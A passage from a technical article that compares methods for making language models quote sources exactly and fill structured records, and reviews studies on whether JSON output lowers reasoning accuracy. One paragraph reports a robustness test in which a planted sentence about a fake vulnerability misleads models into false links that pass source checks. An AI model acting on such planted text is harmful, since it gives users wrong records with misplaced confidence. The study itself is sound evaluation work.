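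Signé and colleagues tested three small open models on four sets of questions. They compared their method with SEMQA, an earlier approach in which the model also puts quotations in brackets but generates them without constraints. In one SEMQA answer, the model quoted "anyone in the general public" where the source text had only "anyone". The table shows the change from SEMQA to constrained decoding. I calculated the last column from the precision, recall and accuracy reported for one aviation and space dataset. In that dataset, 24.6% of the questions have no answer in the passage.

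| Model | Quotations that are exact (%) | Quotations that match the reference answer (%) | Seconds per answer | Unanswerable questions answered anyway (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.0 → 100 | 20.1 → 21.4 | 1.3 → 2.8 | 41 → 43 |
| Mistral Nemo | 63.9 → 98.5 | 24.1 → 28.4 | 1.6 → 3.1 | 59 → 70 |
| Qwen3 4B | 87.1 → 100 | 32.8 → 32.6 | 1.3 → 2.9 | 44 → 46 |

Constrained decoding made nearly all quotations exact, but for two of the three models it barely changed how many matched the reference answer. Those scores are low partly because one dataset has long free-form answers that no quotation is likely to match. Constrained decoding also didn't help the models abstain. They still answered 43% to 70% of the questions that the passage couldn't answer.

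According to the paper's abstract, fewer than 40% of the quotations that existing hybrid methods produce in technical domains are exact. That figure comes from one combination, Mistral Nemo with SEMQA on a set of medical questions, where 37.1% were exact. SEMQA's averages for the three models were between 64% and 87%.

The few inexact quotations under the constraint seem to come from tokens that combine the opening bracket with a letter, which the software doesn't recognise as the start of a quotation. The constraint also doesn't apply when a model states a fact without opening a bracket. The extra time is greatest for long sources. On the medical questions with the longest passages, answers took 6.0 to 6.6 seconds, compared with 1.6 to 2.5 for SEMQA.

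Copying can also make a model faster. *When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes CopyGen as copy-constrained decoding. The method adds a small trained component to an existing model. When the end of the model's output matches a stretch of the source, this component determines whether to start copying and how many tokens to propose. The model then scores the proposed tokens, and a learned correction raises or lowers the scores in doubtful places. The software outputs the proposed text up to the first token that fails.

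Averaged over three models and four tasks, CopyGen raised the share of exactly reproduced passages from 51.9% to 70.3% and made generation about 15 times faster. In two optimised systems for running models, it made generation about six times faster. CopyGen steers the model towards copying but does not guarantee an exact copy.

Extracting contract clauses into JSON was the task closest to filling in a typed record, and CopyGen's gain there was small, from 13.7% to 23.6%. Further training on examples, without CopyGen, brought the average to 95.0%, and adding CopyGen to the trained models made almost no difference. A stricter rule that permitted only continuations found in the source scored zero on this task. One likely reason is that quotation marks and line breaks inside a JSON text value have to be written differently than in the contract, so an exact copy can make the JSON invalid.

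### Tagging passages in place

A copied quotation can still be ambiguous. If a ticket mentions 2 March twice, once as the order date and once as the day the parcel came, you can't tell from the string "2 March" which mention the model used. Tagging avoids this by having the model reproduce the whole input and put labelled tags around the parts it selects.

*Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (Štulc and Drchal, 2026) uses software to make the model copy the input unchanged while adding tags. A cursor tracks how much of the input the model has copied, and at each step a mask permits only tokens that continue the input from that point or form a valid tag. The model can stop only after copying everything. Removing the tags from a finished output therefore gives back exactly the original text, and the cursor records the position of each tagged passage.

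Štulc and Drchal tested six open models on six datasets, covering tasks such as finding names, answering legal questions and marking translation errors. The guarantee failed in 56 of 255,312 generations (0.022%). In each failure, a reasoning model either ran out of tokens or never finished its reasoning. With the same prompts but no constraint, 34.6% of outputs changed the input text.

They also compared tagging with a version of the quotation method in which the model lists passages in JSON with some surrounding context. Software failed to find 8.5% of those passages in the input. Enforcing the JSON schema with XGrammar didn't reduce this share, which was then 9.2%.

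Even so, tagging was less accurate than quotation on four of the six datasets and about equal on the other two. Accuracy here means F1, which combines precision (how much of the selected text is right) with recall (how much of the right text the model selected). The results varied a lot. On the legal questions, Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning scored 41.8 with tagging and 17.4 with quotation. On finding names in 12 languages, the same model with a little reasoning scored 54.4 with tagging and 89.4 with quotation.

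When tagging, the model goes through every possible passage and tends to tag too many. On the legal questions, the passages it selected averaged 138 characters, while the reference passages averaged 63. It also mislabelled text that was in the source. In one collection of news stories, when models correctly marked an organisation's name, they labelled it a location 31.7% of the time.

The mask adds no measurable time per token, but copying the whole input takes many tokens. Without reasoning, tagging generated 3.6 times as many tokens as quotation on the legal passages. The extra output is minor for a five-sentence refund ticket but large for a contract. The method also requires control over each decoding step, so it doesn't work through a service that returns only text.

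A classifier can mark passages without generating any text. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) built a system that answers questions about research papers only with passages from those papers. Their 150-million-parameter classifier labels each token as evidence or not. They trained it on about 21,000 examples labelled by a language model and tested it on 100 pairs of a query and a paper section, which they annotated themselves.

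| System | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 65.4 | 45.4 | 53.6 |
| GLM-5 (best language model) | 44.5 | 53.8 | 48.7 |
| Mistral Small, prompted for longer passages | 34.2 | 73.0 | 46.6 |

The classifier took about half a second per pair on an ordinary processor. Its main advantage was that it abstained more often. In 53 of the 100 pairs, the section had nothing relevant to the query. The classifier selected no text in 60 pairs, but Mistral did so in only 35, so Mistral must have selected text from at least 18 irrelevant sections. All of that text was really in the sections, so a check for verbatim copying would have passed it. The test had only 20 queries, and the annotators found relevance hard to judge.

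### A real date in the wrong field

Constrained copying and tagging, like the text search, would let the refund agent enter 2 March as the delivery date and cite "I ordered the blender on 2 March". The program would then refuse the refund. If the model had entered null and the order system had returned 12 March, which is 25 days ago, the customer would have got the money back.

A developer could add a rule that the passage for a delivery date must contain a word like "arrived", "delivered" or "came". This rule would reject the passage above. But the customer's full sentence is "I ordered the blender on 2 March and the jug was cracked when it came." If the model cites the whole sentence, the wrong date passes because the sentence contains "came". Requiring short quotations helps a little, though a short quotation can leave out the words that show what a date refers to.

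The same thing happens in real systems. In the satellite tests, a wrong value of 65 g passed the general check because the quoted sentence contained "65 g", and only a rule written for that field removed it. In *VERDICT*, 15 of the 235 numeric values were in the article but under the wrong field of the record. The paper correctly counts these as traceable in its reported rate of 98.3%. In *FinVerify*, a number with a genuine quotation can still have the wrong period or unit, and the paper doesn't measure how often this leads to a wrong verdict.

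A source check also can't show whether the source is true. If the customer writes that the blender arrived on 30 March when it actually arrived on 1 March, the model should record 30 March as the customer's statement, and every check will pass. The shop needs its own delivery records to find the error.

### What do extraction errors consist of?

How much a source check helps depends on how many errors are invented text. In *An Empirical Study on Information Extraction using Large Language Models*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2024) sorted the errors that GPT-4 made on four tasks, such as finding names or pairs of related things. Text that didn't exist in the input made up between 0% and 4.3% of the errors on each task. These shares understate the problem slightly, because many of the errors were omissions, which can't contain invented text. Among only the wrong or extra answers, 38 of 1,880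 (2%) were absent from the input, and the share was 10% on the task of finding related pairs.

Much more often, GPT-4 missed a passage or selected one that the reference answers didn't include. Some of those extra selections were probably right, since Han and colleagues think the reference answers were incomplete. On the name-finding task, about half of the wrong or extra answers had the right text with the wrong label. Newer models show a similar pattern.

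Qian asked models to extract the attackers, software vulnerabilities and attack techniques from 315 reports on cyberattacks. Two inexpensive models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, found 81% to 98% of the reference items in the test reports, but only 6% to 34% of what they extracted was in the reference. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol did about as badly on vulnerabilities. Two other language models then classified a sample of 360 extracted items, and Qian used the sample to estimate the make-up of the whole:

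| Kind of item | Estimated share (%) |
|---|---|
| Background mention, such as a vulnerability from a different attack | 65.6 |
| Relevant to the attack but not in the reference | 19.9 |
| Correct | 10.0 |
| In the reference but judged irrelevant | 2.7 |
| No support in the text | 1.2 |
| Other | 0.6 |

Qian describes these as shares of false positives, but they add up to 100% only if they include the items that matched the reference. Without those items, background mentions would be about 75% of the false positives and items with no support about 1.4%. Either way, a search of the source text would have caught very few of the errors.

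This result has three limitations. The reference lists only the main items for each attack, with at most two vulnerabilities per report, whereas GLM-5.3-Flash extracted 15 on average, so some of the "errors" are disagreements about what to list. The test for whether a report mentions an item was lenient, so 1.2% is a lower bound. No human experts checked the classifications.

The figures differ in audits of other tasks. In *ConstructCIE* (2026), which uses descriptions of construction accidents, text absent from the source made up 87.4% of a small Llama model's errors with one extraction method and 28.8% with another. With the second method, a larger share of the errors were passages that did appear in the source but were wrong or imprecise. In *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts* (2026), models assigned biomedical concepts to passages, which requires interpretation. In 57% of 104 apparent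 false positives, the models either generalised too far or drew an inference that the passage didn't support. A model could attach a genuine quotation to each of these. Another 17% were correct but missing from the reference.

These audits are consistent with the high fabrication rates in Usman's tests, where the input had no customer replies. A report on a cyberattack contains many real vulnerabilities, so a model can usually pick one from the text rather than invent one. A source check should catch more errors when the input has nothing that resembles an answer than when it has many plausible candidates, as with padded lists, where much of the padding was real text.

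With careful prompting, the errors that remain can be mostly source text placed in the wrong field. *TASCopilot* (2026), an assistant for physicists who use neutron scattering, prompts for a short exact quotation for every fact and records which sample the fact belongs to. One of its developers reviewed 60 random records and found two values in the wrong field but no unsupported values. With a sample this small, the true rate of unsupported values could still be almost 5%.

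### Scoring each field

A text search can't judge meaning, so a developer may want a second model to read the ticket and the record together. Goh and Mueller propose such a method, CONSTRUCT, which scores each field from 0 to 1. It makes five calls to a verifier model in parallel. In some calls the verifier scores every field, in some it scores the whole record, and in others it names any suspicious fields before scoring the record. A field that the verifier names gets 0.1 from that call, and the other fields get 0.9. A field's final score is the average of its scores.

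For the whole record, CONSTRUCT also combines the field scores $S_1, \dots, S_n$ with a harmonic mean, which low scores pull down sharply:

$$S_{\text{doc}} = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1/S_i}$$

If the refund record's four fields scored 0.98, 0.20, 0.90 and 0.97, their ordinary average would be 0.76 and their harmonic mean would be 0.49. The harmonic mean is more suitable here because one wrong field makes the whole record wrong. CONSTRUCT averages the harmonic mean with the verifier's direct scores for the record.

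Goh and Mueller tested the scores on records from five models, with the small GPT-4.1-mini as the verifier. They measured how reliably each method scored wrong outputs below correct ones. CONSTRUCT did better than scoring all the fields in one request or scoring each field in a separate request, which costs more. They also list confusion between similar dates in a document among the models' recurring errors, so the method targets a kind of mistake that a text search misses.

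Cleanlab, which also has a commercial interest in these results, publishes the code. Finance and insurance companies use the method. Goh and Mueller describe customer teams that review 1% to 5% of cases by hand and automate the rest, but the experiments don't show that reviewing so few cases is safe.

Qian gives reasons to be cautious about confidence scores in general. The models' stated confidence averaged 80% or more, even though at most about a third of the items were correct. Counting how often each item came back across five extractions worked better. Of the vulnerabilities ranked highest by this count, 17% to 19% were in the reference, compared with 5% to 6% of all extracted vulnerabilities. This ranking helps a person decide what to review, but most of the highest-ranked items were still wrong.

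Qian also added one sentence about a fake vulnerability to each of 45 reports. Even when the sentence stated that the vulnerability had nothing to do with the attack, DeepSeek-V4-Flash linked the two in 26.7% of cases and GLM-5.3-Flash in 4.5%. The fake vulnerability would pass a source check because it was in the text. The models also gave such false links above-average confidence. Asking a model to verify its own output didn't solve the problem. Nobody has run the same test on CONSTRUCT.

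A refund agent could use a text search to reject invented passages and a field score to choose which of the remaining records a person should read. The shop would have to set the score threshold using tickets it has already checked, because Qian found that a fixed threshold from one collection of reports didn't carry over to another.

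## Does producing structured output make models reason worse?

The refund agent mostly copies facts from a ticket, which takes little reasoning. Other records need answers that a model has to work out, such as how much to refund when one item of a discounted set arrives broken. If a model calculates that amount less accurately in JSON than in English prose, using a typed record introduces errors. The format penalty is the accuracy lost this way.

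The dispute over how much structured output harms reasoning began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam and colleagues, 2024). *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) summarises the result as a 10–30% loss in reasoning performance under strict formats, and explains that JSON mode can make a model fill in the answer field before it has finished reasoning. dottxt, the company behind the Outlines engine, published a reply in 2024. According to *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026), the reply blamed unfair comparisons between constrained and unconstrained runs. Three studies from 2026 each give a different explanation for the loss.

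### Is it the request or the decoder?

A developer who wants JSON usually asks for it in the prompt and then enforces it with constrained decoding. To measure the effect of each step, researchers give a model the same questions in three conditions: free text, JSON requested, and JSON requested and enforced. They attribute any drop in accuracy between the first two conditions to the request, and any further drop in the third to constrained decoding.

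Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, attribute most of the accuracy loss to asking for a format rather than to enforcing it during decoding. They tested ten models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The required structure had a field for reasoning followed by a field for the answer, and a correct answer counted even if the model broke the format. Across the six open models, asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 56% to 92%.

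The next table covers JSON only and averages the changes over the three tests. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Model | Free text | Change, JSON requested | Change, JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1 | −6.8 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | −8.3 | −12.1 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | −2.0 | −2.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7 | −5.3 | −9.1 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9 | −5.9 | −7.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2 | −2.2 | −3.1 |
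| GPT-5 nano | 61.9 | −5.9 | −3.3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8 | +4.7 | +1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6 | +1.5 | +1.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9 | +1.9 | +4.3 |

Every open model did worse in JSON than in free text, as did GPT-5 nano, an older closed model. The three newer closed models did slightly better in JSON, and much of their gain came from the logic puzzles. Lee and colleagues read 100 puzzles per model that GPT-5.4 nano and Grok had solved only in a structured format, and found that the free-text failures were mostly real reasoning errors. The reasoning field seems to have made these models work through the clues more carefully. These are the cheaper models of their families, and all three companies have released stronger ones since, so any loss in accuracy from JSON is probably small for most people who use a closed model today.

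Closed models can still fail badly in a format they rarely encounter. GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on the mathematics test when XML was enforced. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation.

The decoder's effect was also larger on the mathematics test in JSON than its 1.6-point average. Asking for JSON lowered the six open models' scores on that test by 6.6 points on average, and enforcing it lowered them by another 4.3. SmolLM3-3B lost 11.9 points from the request and 10.9 more from the decoder. So for small open models that do calculations in JSON, the decoder lowers scores nearly as much as the prompt does.

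Verma (2026) comes to the opposite conclusion in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a book of measurements on running open models. Verma gave three models 200 school-level word problems from the GSM8K test, five times each.

| Result | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in free text (%) | 83.9 | 90.9 | 73.8 |
| Accuracy with JSON requested (%) | 80.5 | 95.1 | 79.5 |
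| Accuracy with JSON enforced (%) | 55.2 | 93.9 | 75.1 |
| Cost of request (points) | 3.4 | −4.2 | −5.7 |
| Cost of decoder (points) | 25.3 | 1.2 | 4.4 |

Prompting for JSON raised the scores of two of the models and lowered Llama's by 3.4 points. Enforcing JSON in the decoder lowered scores by between 1.2 and 25.3 points. Verma calls the gpt-oss result noisy, so the claim that enforcement substantially lowers scores depends mainly on the Llama result.

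In Verma's first run, Qwen3-8B scored 27.2% in free text, although it normally scores about 92% on this test. Verma had left its thinking mode on, and the long reasoning hit the token limit before the model reached an answer. A less suspicious researcher could have published the low score as an effect of the format, so other results in this literature may contain similar errors.

Nguyen and colleagues found no loss in accuracy from having the decoder enforce a format. They tested ten open models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters, on tasks that included GSM8K and joining the last letters of four or eight names. Each comparison used the same prompt and required format, and changed only whether the decoder enforced that format. In the letter tasks, enforcement never lowered a model's average accuracy. It often made no difference, but the gain was large when a model had been breaking the format.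 Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy rose from 23.1% to 86.7% on four names.

Nguyen and colleagues counted a correct answer as wrong if it wasn't in the required format. This included correct JSON inside a Markdown code fence, which many programs would accept. They argue that a developer who is happy with a code fence should write a schema that allows one.

They report separately on constraints that add knowledge about the answer, such as requiring exactly four letters. On four names, enforcing the JSON format didn't improve Llama3-8B's score, but also requiring four letters raised it from 53.6% to 71.0%. One model listed the letters o, y, a, a and then answered "oya", and the length rule made it write "oyaa". Requiring the refund agent's order number to have five digits is a rule of this kind. It could prevent a dropped digit, but that wouldn't show whether JSON harms reasoning.

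### What masking does to a whole record

Part of the disagreement is about mathematics, and on the mathematics the two sides agree. Masking divides each permitted token's probability by the feasible mass $\alpha(h_t)$, the share the model had already given to permitted tokens. The probability of a whole record $z = (z_1, \dots, z_T)$ given a prompt $x$ is the product of its steps. So if $\rho$ is the model's own distribution over outputs and $\rho_q$ is the distribution after masking, then for any valid record

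$$\rho_q(z \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(z_t \mid h_t)}{\alpha(h_t)} = \frac{\rho(z \mid x)}{\prod_{t=1}^{T} \alpha(h_t)}$$

Reddy and colleagues use this equation to explain why constrained decoding does harm, and Nguyen and colleagues use it to prove that it doesn't.

Every $\alpha$ is at most 1, so masking never makes a valid record less likely. But it raises the probability of some records much more than others. Suppose the refund record has another field, "problem", whose value must be "damaged" or "late". The model begins with "damaged" 60% of the time and then usually closes the quotation mark. It begins with "late" 40% of the time, but usually goes on to write "late-reported damage", which isn't on the list.

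| Output | Probability without masking | Product of $\alpha$ | Probability with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| damaged | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| late | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| anything else | 0.42 | – | 0 |

With masking, "damaged" is only 1.5 times as likely as "late", down from 13.5 times without it. The decoder permits "late" because a valid record can start that way, but it then blocks the continuation "-reported damage" and allows only a closing quotation mark. As a result, a parcel the model would have described as damaged is recorded as late.

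One way to avoid this is to let the model write freely and discard every output that breaks the schema, which would keep the odds at 13.5 to 1. But this is impractically slow when valid outputs are rare. Grammar-aligned decoding methods try to approximate the same result. Lee and colleagues didn't test any of these methods, but they argue that even a perfect one would recover little, because they found only a small loss from the decoder.

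Reddy and colleagues measure the distortion with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For one masked step it comes to $\log(1/\alpha(h_t))$, and for the whole output it is the average total over the steps:

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \rho_q}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{1}{\alpha(h_t)}\right]$$

A step with $\alpha = 0.5$ adds 0.7 to the total, and a step with $\alpha = 0.01$ adds 4.6. Forced punctuation, such as the opening brace, often has a low $\alpha$ because the model was about to write prose. Reddy and colleagues argue that each forced token leaves the model in a context it would rarely have produced, and that this context affects the tokens that carry the answer.

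In their example, the question is "If 3(2x−1) = 81, what is x?" and the schema has a single answer field. The constrained model answered 27, which is the value of 2x − 1. When it could write a free draft first, it correctly answered 14. But the schema also left the model no room for working, which may explain the error, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of structured output.

The size of $D$ doesn't show whether accuracy will go up or down. For any score between 0 and 1 that gives invalid outputs zero, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in the average score to $\sqrt{D/2}$. If $D$ is 0.02, the average can move by at most 10 points in either direction. If $D$ is 2 or more, the limit is at least 100 points, so it doesn't rule out any change. Forcing a single opening brace that had a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3 to $D$. The inequality is therefore reassuring only when the model was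 going to write JSON anyway.

### Why masking can't lower strict accuracy

The theorem from Nguyen and colleagues concerns the final answer. Fix the prompt $x$ and the reasoning $R$ that the model has already written, and let $Y^*$ be the correct answer. By the equation above,

$$P_C(Y^* \mid x, R) = \frac{P(Y^* \mid x, R)}{\prod_{t} \alpha_t} \;\geq\; P(Y^* \mid x, R)$$

where $P_C$ is the probability with masking and $\alpha_t$ is the permitted probability at each step on the way to $Y^*$. Masking therefore makes the correct answer at least as likely as before. It makes it strictly more likely if the mask removes any token along that path to which the model had given some probability.

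The proof needs several assumptions:

- the schema permits the correct answer;
- the prompt and the reasoning are the same with and without masking;
- an answer counts as correct only if it is in the required format;
- at every step, some permitted token has a probability above zero.

Fixing the reasoning looks like the most restrictive of these, since the complaint about JSON is that it spoils the reasoning. But strict scoring makes that assumption unnecessary. Let $G$ be the set of all valid records that have the right answer, whatever their reasoning field contains. Each record in $G$ becomes at least as likely under masking, so their total does too:

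$$\sum_{z \in G} \rho_q(z \mid x) \;\geq\; \sum_{z \in G} \rho(z \mid x)$$

The same holds if the software always picks the most likely token. When the model's top choices already form a valid and correct record, masking removes only less likely tokens.

So if strict accuracy falls by more than chance would explain when developers turn on enforcement, something other than the masking rule must have caused the drop. On GSM8K, the 14-billion-parameter model that Reddy and colleagues tested scored 91.1% when the format was only requested and 86.4% when it was enforced, both under strict scoring. The two runs may have used different prompts or token limits, or the engine may have blocked something that the scorer accepted, such as a line break between fields.

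Models can become less accurate when the schema excludes the answers the prompt asks for. Nguyen and colleagues asked four models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", but had the decoder permit only other words, such as "Good", "Enjoyable", "Bad" and "Disappointing". Accuracy was 6 to 9 points lower than when the decoder permitted the two words in the prompt. A developer who tells the refund agent to classify complaints as "angry" or "calm" and then enforces an enum of "negative" and "positive" risks the same problem.

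Another limit of the theorem is that it compares enforced JSON with requested JSON, not with free text, so requesting JSON could halve a model's accuracy without contradicting the theorem. The same paper reports a similar drop. On four names, Llama3-8B got 71.0% right when it reasoned in free text and wrote only the answer in JSON, but 2.0% when it had to reason inside enforced JSON.

### How one model can gain and lose at once

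Suppose a model answers a question in prose with probability 0.9 and in JSON with probability 0.1. Its prose answers are right 95% of the time and its JSON answers 30% of the time. A mask then forbids prose. Assume the mask changes the model's probabilities only at the opening brace, so $\alpha$ is 0.1 there and 1 everywhere else.

| Outcome | Without masking | With masking |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer in JSON | 0.03 | 0.30 |
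| Wrong answer in JSON | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| Right answer in prose | 0.855 | 0 |
| Wrong answer in prose | 0.045 | 0 |

Under strict scoring, masking raised accuracy from 0.03 to 0.30. If correct prose answers also count, masking lowered the same model's accuracy on the same question from 0.885 to 0.30. The theorem applies to the first row of the table, while most complaints about constrained decoding are about the third.

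The share of outputs that are valid but wrong, shown in the second row, rose from 7% to 70%. This may be the most important result for an agent, because a program can detect prose where it expected JSON but can't detect a wrong number in a valid record.

The experiments of Reddy and colleagues contain a real case of this. They report the accuracy of six models on 500 competition problems in two tables. One counts a correct answer in any format, and the other also requires the output to be valid. The third and fourth columns below are comparable if both used the same prompt with the schema in it, as their descriptions suggest. All figures are percentages.

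| Model | Plain prompt, any format | Schema in prompt, any format | Schema in prompt, valid only | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.6 | 20.6 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6 | 41.4 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 54.2 | 50.3 | 30.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.4 | 71.2 | 40.4 | 43.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 27.0 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.0 | 70.8 | 47.0 | 47.6 |

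Reddy and colleagues compare the "any format" columns with the last one. They conclude that the request lowers scores by at most 5.2 points and that the decoder causes most of the drop, which by subtraction is 9.4 to 27.6 points. Compared with the "valid only" column, though, the decoder barely changed the average, raising it from 27.6% to 29.0%.

So these models often produced the right answer in output that a JSON parser couldn't read. Enforcement made nearly all of their outputs readable but lost most of those right answers. One possible reason is that mathematical notation uses many backslashes, which have to be doubled in JSON. When a model starts to write a fraction in its usual notation, enforcement may block the token it would otherwise produce next.

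Enforcing the format lowers the score here by about 20 points if the developer's alternative is a second model that can extract the answer from a badly formatted response. It doesn't lower the score if the alternative is a program that reads only valid JSON.

### Why the studies still disagree

Differences in scoring explain much of the disagreement between the studies, but not all of it. Lee and colleagues counted correct answers in any format, as Reddy and colleagues did, but found a much smaller drop in accuracy from the decoder. All three disputed studies include Qwen3-8B, which makes it easier to see what else differs between them.

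| Study | Test | Free reasoning (%) | JSON requested (%) | JSON enforced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | competition mathematics | 84.0 | 74.9 | 68.4 |
| Verma | school word problems | 90.9 | 95.1 | 93.9 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | school word problems | 91.4 | 56.7 | 90.9 |

In the last row, "free reasoning" means the model reasoned in free text and then gave its answer in enforced JSON. The 56.7% is low because only 62.6% of those outputs parsed. Of those that parsed, about 91% were right, the same as in the neighbouring columns. So on school word problems, neither Verma nor Nguyen and colleagues found that JSON made this model reason noticeably worse. On competition problems, asking for JSON lowered the model's score by 9 points, and enforcing it with the decoder lowered the score by another 6.5.

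Task difficulty is therefore probably part of the answer. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) argues that models can handle the format and the problem together only if they have capacity to spare. This would also fit the good results of the newer closed models, but it is hard to test because the only measure of "spare capacity" is how well the model does.

Structured output may make models reason worse partly because it changes the length of their answers. Lee and colleagues found that 71% of structured outputs were shorter than the free-text answer to the same question, and the median difference across all pairs was 162 tokens shorter. Answers that had been right in free text were most likely to become wrong when the structured output was much shorter or much longer. This held with and without masking. Some of those changes are due to chance, because the researchers took only one sample per question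 at a high temperature, and a second free-text run would also have changed some answers.

Verma's 25-point loss for Llama 3.1 8B is harder to explain as a property of the model. Reddy and colleagues tested the same model on the same kind of word problems, also with enforced JSON, and it scored 80.9%, compared with 55.2% in Verma's test. Verma used only 200 problems, but sampling error is far too small to explain the 26-point gap between the two studies. The schema is a plausible cause. Reddy and colleagues required a list of steps before the answer, and Verma's chapter doesn't show which fields the schema had. Verma also found no change when enforcing a schema on this model's tool calls, which were already valid without it.

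The program that extracts the answers may also account for some of the apparent loss in accuracy. Verma scored the same set of Qwen3-8B outputs with three different extractors and got accuracies from 54.6% to 90.4%. The chapter on JSON doesn't specify which extractor it used. Lee and colleagues had the same problem because their first scoring program missed correct answers in unfamiliar markup. When they replaced it with a language model, the average loss from formatting on mathematics fell from 10.1 points to 6.6, so more than a third of the apparent loss came from failures to read the answers.

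Even the type of the answer field can affect a model's score. When Reddy and colleagues changed it from text to an integer, a 1.5-billion-parameter model dropped from 49.4% to 45.9%. They report a drop of 18.6 points for a 3-billion-parameter model, but their starting figure of 81.6% doesn't match the 73.2% in their main results, so the true drop may be nearer 10 points. These drops are consistent with the theorem because the text "18" with quotation marks and the number 18 without them are different strings, and a model may produce one more readily than the other.

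### Reasoning first and structuring afterwards

All of these studies except Verma's recommend letting the model work out the answer in free text before it writes the record. Developers have three common ways to do this. They can make two calls, one to answer and one to convert the answer. They can use a reasoning model, which thinks before its structured output begins. Or they can have the model reason in ordinary text and switch to constrained decoding for the last few tokens of the same response.

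Reddy and colleagues call their two-call version draft-conditioned constrained decoding. The model writes a draft $y$ with no constraints, and then writes the record with the draft in its context. The mask is the same as before, but the permitted probability at each step becomes

$$\alpha(h_t; y) = \sum_{a \in A(h_t)} \pi(a \mid h_t, y)$$

An opening brace is a more likely token once the model has drafted a full solution and been told to convert it, so $\alpha$ is higher and masking causes less distortion. The draft also lets the model work through the problem before formatting the answer. Averaged over six models and four tests, strict accuracy rose from 32.9% to 43.5%. On GSM8K, it rose from 15.2% to 39.0% for the smallest model and from 86.4% to 95.2% for the largest.

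Lee and colleagues tested both two calls and thinking on their open models, with these results for the 72 combinations of model, test and format:

| Remedy | Average change (points) | Significantly better | Significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two calls | +6.8 | 42 | 2 |
| Thinking before the output | +9.2 | 43 | 11 |

Two calls also often produce better answers than free text. OLMo 3.1 32B scored 8 points higher on the science questions with two calls than with free text. Removing the harm caused by the format can't explain scores above the free-text level, so some of the benefit probably comes from a second attempt at the question.

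The single-response method adds the least overhead. Nguyen and colleagues report that it added fewer than 15 tokens and matched or beat reasoning inside enforced JSON in nearly every comparison. The difference was only half a point for Qwen3-8B on word problems, but often more than 50 points for small models on the letter tasks.

A draft can't do much about a question the model gets wrong. If a fraction $d$ of drafts are right, the second step keeps a fraction $p$ of the right ones and repairs a fraction $r$ of the wrong ones, then

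$$\text{final accuracy} = d\,p + (1-d)\,r$$

For the 3-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, Reddy and colleagues measured $d = 0.542$, $p = 0.836$ and $r = 0.024$, which gives a predicted accuracy of 46.4%, close to the 46.8% they observed. Across the four models they examined, the second step, which only has to copy an answer into a field, repaired at most 3.3% of wrong drafts and spoiled 16% to 27% of right ones. In the constructed example, a model whose prose is right 95% of the time would reach 76% if conversion kept 80% of its right answers. This is much better than 30%, but a developer could do better still by having ordinary software copy the final number.

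The gains also shrink when the number of tokens is tightly limited. With a limit of 600 tokens in total, the 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 14.0% to 17.4% with a draft, compared with 15.0% to 38.2% without the limit. Lee and colleagues report that two calls roughly double the number of tokens. In batched tests on one graphics processor, Reddy and colleagues measured running times 13% to 46% longer than with constrained decoding alone.

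The evidence on whether thinking helps is less consistent. In Lee and colleagues' tests, thinking removed nearly all of the performance loss from structured output on average. But Reddy and colleagues found that a small reasoning model scored 63.2% when it answered freely and 51.2% when they constrained only the answer after its thinking. When the same model wrote a draft and a different small model turned it into the record, the score was 62.6%. Because that setup also introduced a different model, the result doesn't prove that two calls are better than thinking, but it suggests testing a small reasoning model before trusting its final step.

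Forced tool calls, where a setting makes the model call a tool immediately, need particular care in agents. *Capacity, Not Format* warns that forcing a call without a reasoning phase "can be catastrophic", and finds that interfaces that let the model write text before the call largely avoid the loss. The refund agent should therefore be free to write a few sentences about the ticket before it saves the record. Services that apply the grammar only after the model finishes thinking, such as Anthropic's, allow this when thinking is on.

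Better reasoning doesn't necessarily mean fewer unsupported values. These studies measure how often the model finds the answer to questions that have one. When the answer is missing from the source, reasoning first can lead to more unsupported values, as it did with Qwen3.5-9B's padded lists in Barali and Paudel's tests.

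## What information is lost when an agent decides from a record instead of the text?

Even if the refund agent fills in every field correctly, its record leaves out most of the ticket, and in a record-only design the refund program never receives the rest. Often this is harmless, because a comment like "Lovely packaging" has no bearing on a refund. But the omission matters if the ticket mentions a promise somebody made on the phone, which the program needs to decide correctly.

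A record is sufficient for a decision if any two inputs that yield the same record call for the same decision. If $f$ turns a ticket $x$ into a record and $d^*(x)$ is the right decision for that ticket, the record is sufficient when

$$f(x) = f(x') \;\Rightarrow\; d^*(x) = d^*(x') \quad \text{for all tickets } x, x'$$

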